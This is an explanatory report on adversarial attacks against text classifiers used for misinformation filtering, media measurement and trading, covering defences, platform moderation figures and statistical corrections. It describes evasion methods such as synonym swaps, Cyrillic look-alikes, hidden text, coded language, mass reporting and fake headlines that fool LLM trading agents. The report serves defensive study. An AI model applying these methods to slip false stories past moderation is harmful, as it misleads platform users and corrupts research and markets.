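Retraining WDR on RedHerring's film reviews barely helped. The retrained detector still left only 12% to 16% of texts unflagged when the attack was run again. A simpler fix is to ignore the detector when the classifier is very confident. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, when the classifier's confidence is still low. With a threshold of about 0.9, FGWS left 82.6% of RedHerring items unflagged instead of 34.9%, but the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

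An attacker who knows about this rule could keep replacing words until the classifier is confident in the wrong label, and the detector's alarm would then have no effect. RedHerring has not been tried on RTD-Guard, but it reduced the accuracy of WDR, which also depends on how confidence changes when words are removed.

### Cleaning up the text and combining models

Spelling correction repairs misspellings but not correctly spelled replacements, while a language model can attempt to repair both. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) uses a masked language model to replace up to three suspicious words before classification. In a test on AG News items that attacks had caused the classifier to mislabel, this restored the right label for 79.0% of items from one attack and 68.8% from another. It also caused errors on 1.8% of unaltered items that the classifier had labelled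 correctly.

Chai and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the whole text several times. They chose the open model LLaMA because many other models refuse to process harmful content. The detector scores the original and each of the N rewrites, and the system averages the scores, so a phrase that fools the detector in one version has less influence. The paper derives a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict:

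P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) × δ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the decision threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, four rewrites give at least 80% and nine give at least 90%. But the formula assumes that errors on different rewrites are unrelated. If the detector has learned to associate a calm tone with real news, it may make the same mistake on every rewrite.

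The second part of the system is an ensemble, which combines several detectors so that the attacker has to fool most of them. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of four attacks on the Twitter rumours. The attacks included misspellings, replaced words and rephrasing.

| Defence | Highest success rate of the four attacks |
|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 63.4% |
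| SAFER's random substitutes | 61.4% |
| A language model removes the tampering | 34.5% |
| Average over rewrites | 31.9% |
| Average over rewrites and five detectors | 19.7% |

Rewriting helped against every type of attack, but adversarial training did much worse on the rumour test than on AG News. The rumour test is harder because the tweets are short and one of the attacks combined several types of edit.

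The complete system also learns how much weight to give each detector and rewrite, and trains on attacked texts. An attack it had not trained on succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 30.7% when the system used only BERT. With fixed weights, the rate rose only to 14.8%, so most of the benefit came from using several detectors.

Ensembles are weaker when their members make the same mistakes. Chai and colleagues note that some attacks transfer between models, and SEP-Attack often succeeded against SHIELD's combined prediction layers. Five separately trained models should be harder to fool than several layers on one BERT model, but they may still share weaknesses if they learned from the same articles.

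### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can seem strong just because the test used the wrong attack. When Meng and colleagues tested the contrastive model in the first table on texts that TextFooler had built against an ordinary BERT model, 19.7% of the texts fooled it. When TextFooler attacked the contrastive model directly, it succeeded 80.7% of the time.

Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know how the detector works. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. Code is often published, and attackers can also learn a lot from a system's responses. An attack that takes the defence into account is called an adaptive attack.

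Many of the results above come from tests that are easier than an attack designed to beat the defence. In RTD-Guard's tests, attackers could query the classifier but did not try to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker could choose only replacements that ELECTRA finds natural, or keep changing words until the wrong label stays even when any five words are removed. In the final tests of Chai and colleagues' system, all the detectors appear to have faced the same set of attacked texts, which would be easier than an attack on the complete system. Hauser and colleagues' test of random replacements had the same limitation.

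*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) proposes a defence that adds noise to the classifier's internal vectors, so an attacker who tests one word at a time gets unreliable scores. An attacker who can make many queries could submit each version several times and average the scores, so a fair test of a randomised defence would allow those extra queries.

Certified defences don't need an adaptive test for changes within their limit, because the proof already covers every possible attack within that limit. For changes outside the limit, they need the same testing as any other defence.

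### What the protection costs

Adversarial training did the least harm to accuracy. Meng and colleagues' model scored 94.4% on unaltered AG News items, compared with 94.2% after ordinary training, though Hauser and colleagues' version lost almost two points. Their training took 160 hours, but adversarial training requires no extra computation to classify an article afterwards.

RanMASK trades accuracy for a wider guarantee. *Fooling the Textual Fooler* reports that hiding 30% of the words instead of 90% improved RanMASK's accuracy on AG News but made it much easier to attack. SAFER has a similar trade-off. With 20 random substitutes per word, a convolutional network classified 88.5% of film reviews correctly, and 65.6% were both correct and certified. With 100 substitutes the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, but with 1,000 they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

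Voting also multiplies the computing needed for each article. Text-CRS used 100,000 random copies to certify one item. In the RTD-Guard tests, BERT classified 2,444 AG News items in 8.9 seconds, and at that speed 100,000 copies would take about six minutes. A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies.

RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds for the same 2,444 items, about four times as long as classification alone but far less than WDR's 384.1 seconds. Chai and colleagues' system needs more computation because a large language model must write several versions of every text. With ten rewrites and five detectors, it would also need 55 classifications per post.

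| Defence | Protects best against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | word replacements similar to those in training | unfamiliar types of edit | long training |
| Contrastive pretraining | a small share of word replacements | most direct attacks | extra training, but no labels |
| Random masking with a vote (RanMASK) | any replacement or misspelling of a few words | insertions, larger changes and rewriting | lower accuracy; many copies per article |
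| Random synonyms with a vote (SAFER) | replacements from a known list of synonyms | misspellings and words outside the list | many copies per article |
| Detection (RTD-Guard) | odd replacements by an attacker who ignores the detector | fluent rewriting; possibly adaptive attacks and deliberate false alarms | false alarms; about four times the computing |
| Language-model rewriting with an ensemble | a mix of misspellings, replacements and rephrasing | errors that all the detectors share | several rewrites and many classifications per text |

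## What do these attacks mean for a misinformation filter in operation?

Altered posts would make a filter miss more false stories, and lowering the threshold to catch them again could produce about 30 false alarms for each additional false story caught. However, besides analyzing text, platforms track who posts a story, how accounts act together and whether fact-checkers have rated it before. People have tried to disguise text from moderation systems, but there is little public evidence of how often the disguise itself fools a classifier.

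### What platforms use

TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 describes machine learning models as the backbone of its misinformation detection. Automated systems check each video before anyone but the uploader can see it. They analyse images, sound and text, compare the video with earlier violations, and look for signs of fake or automated accounts. Language models can extract the claims from a video for a moderator or fact-checker to assess. TikTok removes a video automatically only when the violation is clear, and passes doubtful cases to human moderators.

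Fact-checkers make few of these decisions directly. In the European Economic Area, TikTok removed 220,091 videos as misinformation in those six months, but only 1,600 of them (0.7%) because of a specific fact-check. Its fact-checking partners assessed 13,267 videos. They also influence other removals indirectly, because their earlier ratings help shape the guidelines that moderators follow.

Facebook gives fact-checkers a larger role outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software predicts which posts are likely to be misinformation from signals such as user reports and comments expressing disbelief. Facebook may show these posts lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed them. Fact-checkers then choose what to rate, and once they rate a post false, the software labels identical and nearly identical copies. Pages that repeatedly share false posts temporarily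 lose reach and advertising income.

Matching copies allows one fact-checking article to label many items. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) counts more than 17 million items on Facebook in the EU that were labelled between July and December 2025 on the basis of about 120,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 140 items per article.

Facebook generally does not label a post that makes a claim similar to a debunked one in different words, because a small change in wording can decide whether a claim is true. This rule protects accurate posts, but it also makes labels easy to evade. Someone can have a language model reword a debunked claim a hundred times, and fact-checkers may have to rate each version separately. The person doing this doesn't need to query a classifier or know how it works.

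In 2025, Meta replaced fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system that X also uses. Users propose notes on misleading posts, and the platform publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports about 900 published notes in the first six months, compared with some 35 million fact-checking labels on Facebook posts in the EU. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the label count includes every matched copy of a post.

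Community Notes has grown since then. Meta now reports more than 50,000 notes and has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Coverage is still thin, at least on Instagram. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes there on just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Notes also do not reduce a post's reach or income, according to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026).

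Swapping a few synonyms is unlikely to fool the people who write and rate notes, so an attacker would do better to target the ratings. The Decoder cites research on X's system in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting in bad faith, could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter scans a million posts, of which 1% are false. It catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. It flags 9,000 false posts and 19,800 true ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged posts are false. Those 28,800 flagged posts are more than twice the number of videos that TikTok's European fact-checkers assessed in six months.

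Now suppose that people who spread false stories alter a fifth of the 9,000 posts that the filter would have caught, and that 40% of these 1,800 attempts succeed, which is within the range of the query-limited attacks described earlier. The filter then misses another 720 false posts, raising the total missed from 1,000 to 1,720.

The platform can lower its threshold until it again catches 9,000 false posts, but it will also flag more true posts. The table shows the result for three possible false-alarm rates.

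| Situation | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31.3% |
| Attack, same threshold | 8,280 | 19,800 | 29.5% |
| Attack, lower threshold, 3% of true posts flagged | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23.3% |
| Attack, lower threshold, 4% of true posts flagged | 9,000 | 39,600 | 18.5% |
| Attack, lower threshold, 5% of true posts flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |

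The actual cost depends on how much the scores of true and false posts overlap. As a rough guide, assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. Under attack, the filter catches 82.8% of false posts and flags 2% of true ones, which puts the centres of the two curves

2.05 + 0.95 = 3.00

standard deviations apart. To catch 90% of the false posts again, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of their curve, or 1.72 above the centre of the curve for true posts. About 4.3% of true posts score higher than that. The filter would then flag about 22,600 more true posts to recover 720 false ones, or 31 for each.

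The first adjustment might have a smaller downside, because attacks that stop as soon as the verdict changes leave the altered posts just below the threshold. Attackers could respond by altering their posts a little more.

The assumption that 1% of posts are false also matters a lot. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers rated posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The share containing false or misleading claims was about 1% on LinkedIn, 8% on Instagram, 11% on X, 12% on YouTube, 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok. These figures give more weight to widely viewed posts and cover only five contentious subjects, such as health and migration. Half of the search terms used to find posts were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, so the share among all posts is probably much lower.

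If 25% of the million posts were false, the same filter would flag 225,000 false posts and 15,000 true ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. The same attack would let 18,000 false posts through. False alarms are therefore the main problem for a filter that scans everything, while missed posts matter more for one that scans only subjects where falsehoods are common.

The 720 in the example is a count of posts, not readers. Most posts reach few people, so an attacker who disguised only the few most popular stories could do more harm than that number suggests.

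### Making true news look false

An attacker may also want a filter to flag accurate reporting. Outsiders can't edit another publisher's article, although they can circulate altered copies. Reader reactions are much easier to manipulate. Facebook treats user reports and disbelieving comments as signs of misinformation, and anyone who controls enough accounts can produce both. The CogniDir experiments, described earlier, showed that malicious comments can mislead detectors that use comments. Whether Facebook's software is as easily misled depends on how much weight it gives comments, which Meta does not explain in its description.

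A fact-checker can clear the article later, but Facebook may already have moved it down the feed. Most news is read soon after publication, so a one-day delay could be enough for the attack to succeed.

The EU's code on disinformation, which TikTok and Meta have signed, lists coordinated mass reporting of legitimate posts among known manipulation tactics. TikTok bans this under its rules on covert influence operations. The list does not indicate how often mass reporting gets true news removed.

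Filters and moderators also make many mistakes without any attack. EU users appealed 62,111 of TikTok's removals for misinformation in the second half of 2025, and TikTok reversed 45,307 of them, or 72.9%. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions of all kinds under EU law, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 72.9% is not TikTok's overall error rate. The reversals equal about a fifth of the 218,163 videos that TikTok removed in the EU, but that share may understate the error rate, since some people with good cases never appeal. A restored video may still be false, because TikTok removes only falsehoods that could cause harm.

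Evasion can lead to false alarms. If attackers disguise enough false stories, the platform may lower its threshold for flagging, and accurate reports will then lose reach even though nobody targeted them.

### Which laboratory assumptions hold in practice?

The assumption that rewriting takes little effort holds. All the covert influence networks in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, and several experimented with producing text and images automatically.

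Attackers can also make many attempts. Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, constantly sets up new fake websites and submits large numbers of low-quality ads. Meta reports that its systems usually block the ads before anyone sees them.

The assumption that attackers can see confidence scores is much less realistic, because a platform normally shows users only the outcome. But attackers can use the outcome too. When TikTok removes a video, it tells the user within seconds or minutes which rule they broke, so the user learns about as much as a hard-label attacker does. Users learn less when a post is moved down the feed, because it can have few views for many other reasons.

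Unlimited queries are unrealistic as well, since both companies restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Making thousands of attempts per text, as in the BeamAttack experiments, would require many accounts, and creating them may itself trigger detection. TREPAT's limit of 50 attempts is more realistic. A transfer attack would avoid the problem only if the attacker had good surrogate models.

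The biggest difference between laboratory detectors and moderation on a platform is that the detectors usually judge the text alone. Meta removes covert networks because they use false identities and act together, whatever they post, and rewording a story does not hide that several accounts share an operator. One network in Meta's report promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian official, which even a perfect misinformation detector would not flag.

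Attacks on text are therefore probably most useful to people whose accounts look normal, such as real users who believe the false story they are sharing. They are also useful against any step that depends mainly on wording, including keyword lists and matching against fact-checked posts.

Unlike laboratory attackers, real attackers can write a new false story instead of having to preserve the meaning of an existing text. They can also move the claim from the text into a picture or a recording.

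### Evasion on real platforms

People were disguising text from moderators well before language models made rewriting easy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, PolitiFact described users who misspelled words on purpose, gave anti-vaccine groups innocent names such as "Dance Party", and covered parts of words in images. Some of their posts might have stayed up even without the disguise.

The clearest documented case is from September 2022, when the BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* described several Facebook groups that used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". Hearing (2022) reported in *Fortune* that one group told its 250,000 members to use code words for everything. Meta removed the groups for breaking its misinformation rules, but only after the BBC alerted it to them.

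Moderation had therefore failed to act on very large groups that broke the rules. The emoji is a likely reason, since a text filter can infer little from an emoji unless someone has trained it to recognize the code. Comparing these posts with the same posts in plain words would show how much difference the emoji made.

Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes a similar attempt by an influence operation, aimed mainly at France, that obscured its text "to try to evade" automated detection. Meta kept finding and removing the operation's accounts, so this case doesn't show that the tactic worked. TikTok introduced a policy against evasive techniques in the second half of 2025.

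Disguising a message also makes it harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, written in coded language of five strengths. Seven language models detected less of the misinformation as the coding became stronger, but they also interpreted fewer of the coded terms correctly. The study did not involve human readers, and group members who already know the code would presumably understand it much better than a model.

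These cases differ from campaigns that merely use AI to write. The networks in Meta's 2026 report used AI for profile pictures, biographies, articles and videos. AI can help a campaign produce more content, work in more languages or invent believable people without fooling a text classifier. In its report for the second half of 2025, however, Meta considered its behavioural and technical defences robust against AI, but in the 2026 report it warns that the situation has shifted.

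### What the public figures leave out

A post that evades a filter does not appear in the platform's removal figures. TikTok reports that fewer than 1 in 10,000 views in the European Economic Area in the first half of 2025 went to videos it identified and removed as harmful misinformation. That is far below Science Feedback's 25%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. TikTok's figure covers views of all videos and includes only the harmful falsehoods it found, while Science Feedback examined contentious subjects and counted any misleading claim that might cause public harm. Still, only Science Feedback's figure can include posts that TikTok missed.

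EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. An overall error rate doesn't separate deliberate evasion from ordinary mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions new data on the precision of its enforcement. But precision measures how often a platform is right when it acts, so it leaves out posts the platform should have acted on but didn't.

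Independent researchers cannot easily fill this gap. Science Feedback asked six platforms for random samples of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube offered access through their programming interfaces, and the researchers had to collect posts from the other three with search functions and outside tools. Even a complete sample would not include the classifier's scores, so researchers could see that a false post had stayed up but not whether its wording had fooled the filter.

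The platforms could measure this themselves, since they hold large collections of posts that fact-checkers have rated false. They could reword those posts, run both versions through their classifiers and publish how many of the reworded posts pass.

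## What do these attacks mean for research that counts and measures news?

A supplier that writes 5% of the articles in a news collection could alter them to lower a topic's measured share by three percentage points. In a collection of 100,000 articles, that shift is more than ten times the apparent margin of error, even though the classifier would still be 97% accurate. Researchers can correct the error by reading a random sample of the articles, if the sample is large enough to include altered ones. The direct evidence of harm comes from simulated trading, where altered tweets and headlines reduced returns.

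### From labels to findings

Researchers who measure news add up the labels of many articles and compare the totals, and they seldom care about the label of any one article. For example, *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses language models to label the top stories of ten mainstream publishers by topic, tone and political lean. Its users can look up how much attention each publisher gives a subject, whether the coverage is positive or negative, and how both change over time.

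Traders turn headlines into sentiment scores and combine these scores with price data to decide what to buy or sell. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4's scores predict price movements, especially for smaller companies and bad news.

Media researchers have mostly used labels from text classifiers without correcting for errors. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures of the classifier's performance, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

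Human checks can also miss errors. The people who check the Media Bias Detector read the model's answer and judge whether it is reasonable. Wang and colleagues chose this method because sensible readers often disagree about tone. But checkers who have seen the model's answer may be inclined to accept it, so independent labelling would probably uncover more mistakes.

### Random and directed errors

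A classifier with 97% accuracy mislabels 3,000 of 100,000 articles. If the articles are divided equally among four topics and the classifier mislabels 3% of each, spreading its errors evenly over the other three, business loses 750 articles and gains 750, so its measured share stays at 25%. If all 3,000 errors instead turn business articles into Sci/Tech, accuracy is still 97%, but the measured share of business news falls to 22%.

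Random errors can distort shares too, though usually less. If business made up 10% of the collection and the other topics 30% each, the same 3% error rate would raise its measured share to 10.6%, because the larger topics would lose more articles than they gained. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors also make associations look weaker than they are, while systematic errors push results in a particular direction.

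A classifier's errors can be systematic even without an attacker. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments from news sites. It was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to mislabel comments as toxic if they disclosed racial or ethnic identity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but this link disappeared when they used human labels.

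### How an attack changes a topic share

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier gives each label to articles of each true topic. It links the true shares to the measured ones:

measured share of topic j = Σ_i (true share of topic i) × P(label j | true topic i)

Suppose that business news is 25% of a collection and that the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered articles. One supplier writes 5% of the collection, all of it business news, and alters its articles so that 60% of them receive another label. The supplier writes a fifth of all business news, so the classifier now recognises

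0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 100% = 88%

of business articles. It gives the label Business to no others, so the measured share is 25% × 0.88 = 22%.

With 100,000 articles, the usual 95% margin of error around that 22% is about a quarter of a percentage point. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes, so a larger collection would make the wrong figure look more certain.

The distortion is much greater in a comparison between outlets. All of the supplier's articles are business news, but the classifier would label only 40% of them as business. If the supplier altered its articles for one month, a chart of topics over time would show business coverage falling and then recovering.

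SEP-Attack achieved a success rate of about 60% against BERT on AG News. TextFooler's success rate of 7.5% under the strictest similarity limits would lower the measured share only to 24.6%, but even that change is larger than the margin of error.

### Why an old confusion matrix does not help

Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the true share. With two classes, as *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) explains, the correction is

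p = (p′ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p′ is the measured share of business news. TPR is the proportion of business articles that the classifier labels Business, and FPR is the proportion of other articles that it labels Business.

Suppose a more realistic classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Without an attack, it labels 24% of the collection Business, and the correction gives (0.24 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 25%, the true share. If the supplier disguises 60% of its articles that the classifier would have recognised, the measured share falls to 21.3%. The correction then gives 21.9%, because it still uses a TPR of 90% although the attack has lowered it to 79.2%.

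Practitioners have used this method since at least the 1960s, according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016). It is valid if the proportions of the topics change but the kind of text within each topic stays the same. An attack instead changes the text of articles within a topic and leaves the proportions the same.

### Correcting with hand-coded articles

The solution is to measure the errors in the collection under study. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a classifier's labels for a large collection with human labels for a small random sample:

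corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ [f(X_i) − Y_i]

The first term is the share of the N articles that the classifier labels as business. In the second term, f(X_i) is the classifier's label for each of the n sampled articles and Y_i is the human label. Both labels are 1 for business and 0 for anything else.

Suppose researchers hand-code 500 articles from the attacked collection in the first example. On average, the sample contains 15 business articles that the classifier missed. The second term is then −15/500, or −3%, and the corrected share is 22% + 3% = 25%. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 3.8 points using the 500 human labels alone.

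Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the same idea to samples in which some articles are more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each article's label with

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

In the simplest case, g is the classifier's label. R is 1 if a person coded the article and 0 if not, and π is the probability that it was chosen for coding. With 500 articles chosen out of 100,000, π is 0.005. A coded business article that the classifier missed therefore gets the value 0 + 200 × (1 − 0) = 200 and stands for 200 similar articles. Fifteen such articles add 3,000 to the total, which again restores the missing 3%.

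Researchers can then use the new values in a regression, for example to compare outlets. As the sample grows, the estimates approach the true values and the confidence intervals become valid, however biased the classifier is, even if an attacker caused the bias. This holds only if researchers know π, every article has some chance of selection, and the human labels are correct.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on collections of about 500 texts, with 100 human labels per collection. On a misinformation task, a language model was 77.6% accurate, but the share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. After correction, the interval contained it 96.2% of the time. On a news task where the model was only 40.3% accurate, the corrected interval contained the true share 95.1% of the time,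 but the estimate was hardly more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

Correct human labels are the hardest condition to meet for news topics, so researchers need clear coding rules for borderline stories. A service that monitors news continuously also has to keep coding new articles by hand, because a sample from before an attack contains none of the articles the attacker altered.

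### When a small sample misses the attack

The guarantee is weaker for small samples. The table shows the chance that a random sample misses every altered article that changed class. The second column is for the supplier above, whose disguised articles make up 3% of the collection, and the third is for a supplier a tenth the size.

| Articles hand-coded | 3% of the collection disguised | 0.3% of the collection disguised |
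|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 94% |
| 50 | 22% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | 74% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 22% |

If the sample misses all the disguised articles, the human labels agree perfectly with the classifier's. The correction and its estimated uncertainty are then both zero, and the researchers would report 22% with great confidence. If a sample of 100 includes one disguised article, the corrected share would be 23% with a margin of just under two points, so the interval would still fall just short of the true 25%. Over many samples of 100, the supposed 95% interval would contain the true share only about 80% of the time.

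Intervals were also too narrow in other simulations. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the basic method's 95% interval contained the true value about 87% of the time with 200 labels for 2,000 items. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe problems on a dataset of rare events when only a limited number of items can be labelled. Successfully disguised items are also rare, unless the attacker controls much of the collection.

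Sampling by outlet can help researchers find disguised articles. If a small supplier writes 500 of the 100,000 articles, a random sample of 500 includes two or three of them on average. Researchers could instead code 50 articles from that supplier, a selection probability of π = 0.1, and a smaller proportion from the rest. If the supplier had disguised 60% of its articles, researchers would find about 30 disguised articles among the 50.

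Correcting for labeling errors can also hide real differences. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 language models. Correction methods such as design-based supervised learning reduced false discoveries to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A research team may therefore need more human labels than it planned, even if it has removed the bias.

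### Trading on altered tweets and headlines

In finance, researchers can measure an attack's effect in money. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the attack adds a quote tweet that repeats a real one with a single word changed. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

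The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The better of two search methods reversed 16% to 20% of the models' correct predictions, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. Over about two years of simulated trading, a $10,000 portfolio shrank to about $7,500 even without the attack, and to about $4,300 with it. The attack used the models' gradients, which a real trader would keep private.

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested a more profitable system that needed no such access. It traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, using price forecasts and headline sentiment scored by FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. The system earned 19.2% with news and 7.9% without.

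The researchers simulated an attacker who altered the headlines about one company on one day, and repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with news. The first method replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes, so the system failed to link 99.1% of the headlines to the right stock. The second added "losses and layoffs" in web code that readers can't see, which reversed the measured sentiment of 65.6% of headlines.

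The look-alikes reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average and the hidden words by 3.18, about a third of what the news had added. The worst loss was 17.7 points, after an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. An attack on Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. One changed trade affects how much money is available for all later ones, so the extreme results probably depend a lot on luck, and the averages are more informative. Normalising characters and removing hidden text should stop both methods, but not fluent rewording. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate with fluent text against financial language models such as FinBERT, though its summary gives no trading losses.

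Several newer studies use invented news instead. This is a different problem, because a model that sells in response to a false report of a company's collapse has interpreted the text correctly. In *AutoRedTrader* (2026), synthetic misinformation changed 26.7% of a Bitcoin trading agent's decisions, or 18.3% when the agent also used price history. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, mainly from GPT-4o mini. Fabricated news changed the action or the number of shares 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions.

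Removing a named source or the word "BREAKING" cut the success rate of some false reports from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The agent was responding to signs of credibility that anyone can add, much as misinformation detectors respond to a sober style.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same researchers showed a fake headline to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each sold its entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that reacted this way, one headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic trading halts that did not depend on the language model prevented the crash.

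### Who would want to distort a media study?

Traders have the clearest motive for these attacks, and false financial news has moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Both were hoaxes, not true reports worded to make a classifier misread them.

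The closest documented case of writing for classifiers comes from company filings. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less of the language that algorithms score as negative. To test whether machine readers were the reason, Cao and colleagues looked at what happened after researchers published an influential method for measuring financial tone in 2011, and after BERT appeared in 2018. The effect was stronger in companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside funding.

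The shift to milder words shows that organisations will change their wording when they know how software scores it. This does not prove deception, since choosing milder words is legal and may be accurate. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2021) warn in *When a machine is listening, CEOs talk differently* that the practice could lead to manipulation.

Attackers usually have less to gain from fooling a classifier used in a media study. Still, a publisher might want to look more balanced in a public ranking, a public relations firm might want its client's coverage to seem more positive, and a government might want its outlets to appear to carry less political news. There seems to be no documented case of anyone altering articles for these purposes, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few studies check their labels in a way that would reveal it.

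Researchers can distort their own results more easily than an outsider can. Baumann and colleagues showed that a researcher who chose among models and reworded prompts could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses with no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of real differences. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

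### Deliberate attack or ordinary drift?

News wording changes even when nobody is trying to fool a classifier. A model trained on articles from 2004 has no training examples of the word "bitcoin", and few of many of the rare synonyms that attacks insert. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) explains that counting a classifier's labels becomes less reliable the more new texts differ from the training data. Methods for estimating topic shares may not help, because most tests of them have changed only the class proportions, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023).

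Measured tone can drift for similar reasons. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) reports that the measured tone of identical phrases changed when researchers swapped the politician they referred to. A change of government could therefore alter the measured tone of political news even if journalists wrote the same way. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the effect. In finance, *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) notes that the link between sentiment and returns can reverse, so a trading system may start losing money even without an attack.

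Drift often affects many outlets at once, while an attacker can alter only the articles they control. Sudden errors at one outlet may come from tampering, but also from a new house style or a switch to another news agency. To check, researchers could normalise the characters in that outlet's articles, replace rare words with common synonyms and classify the articles again. If this corrects many labels at that outlet but not at others, deliberate alteration becomes more likely. Researchers can use a fresh hand-coded sample to correct the totals and report accurate shares before anyone has established the cause.
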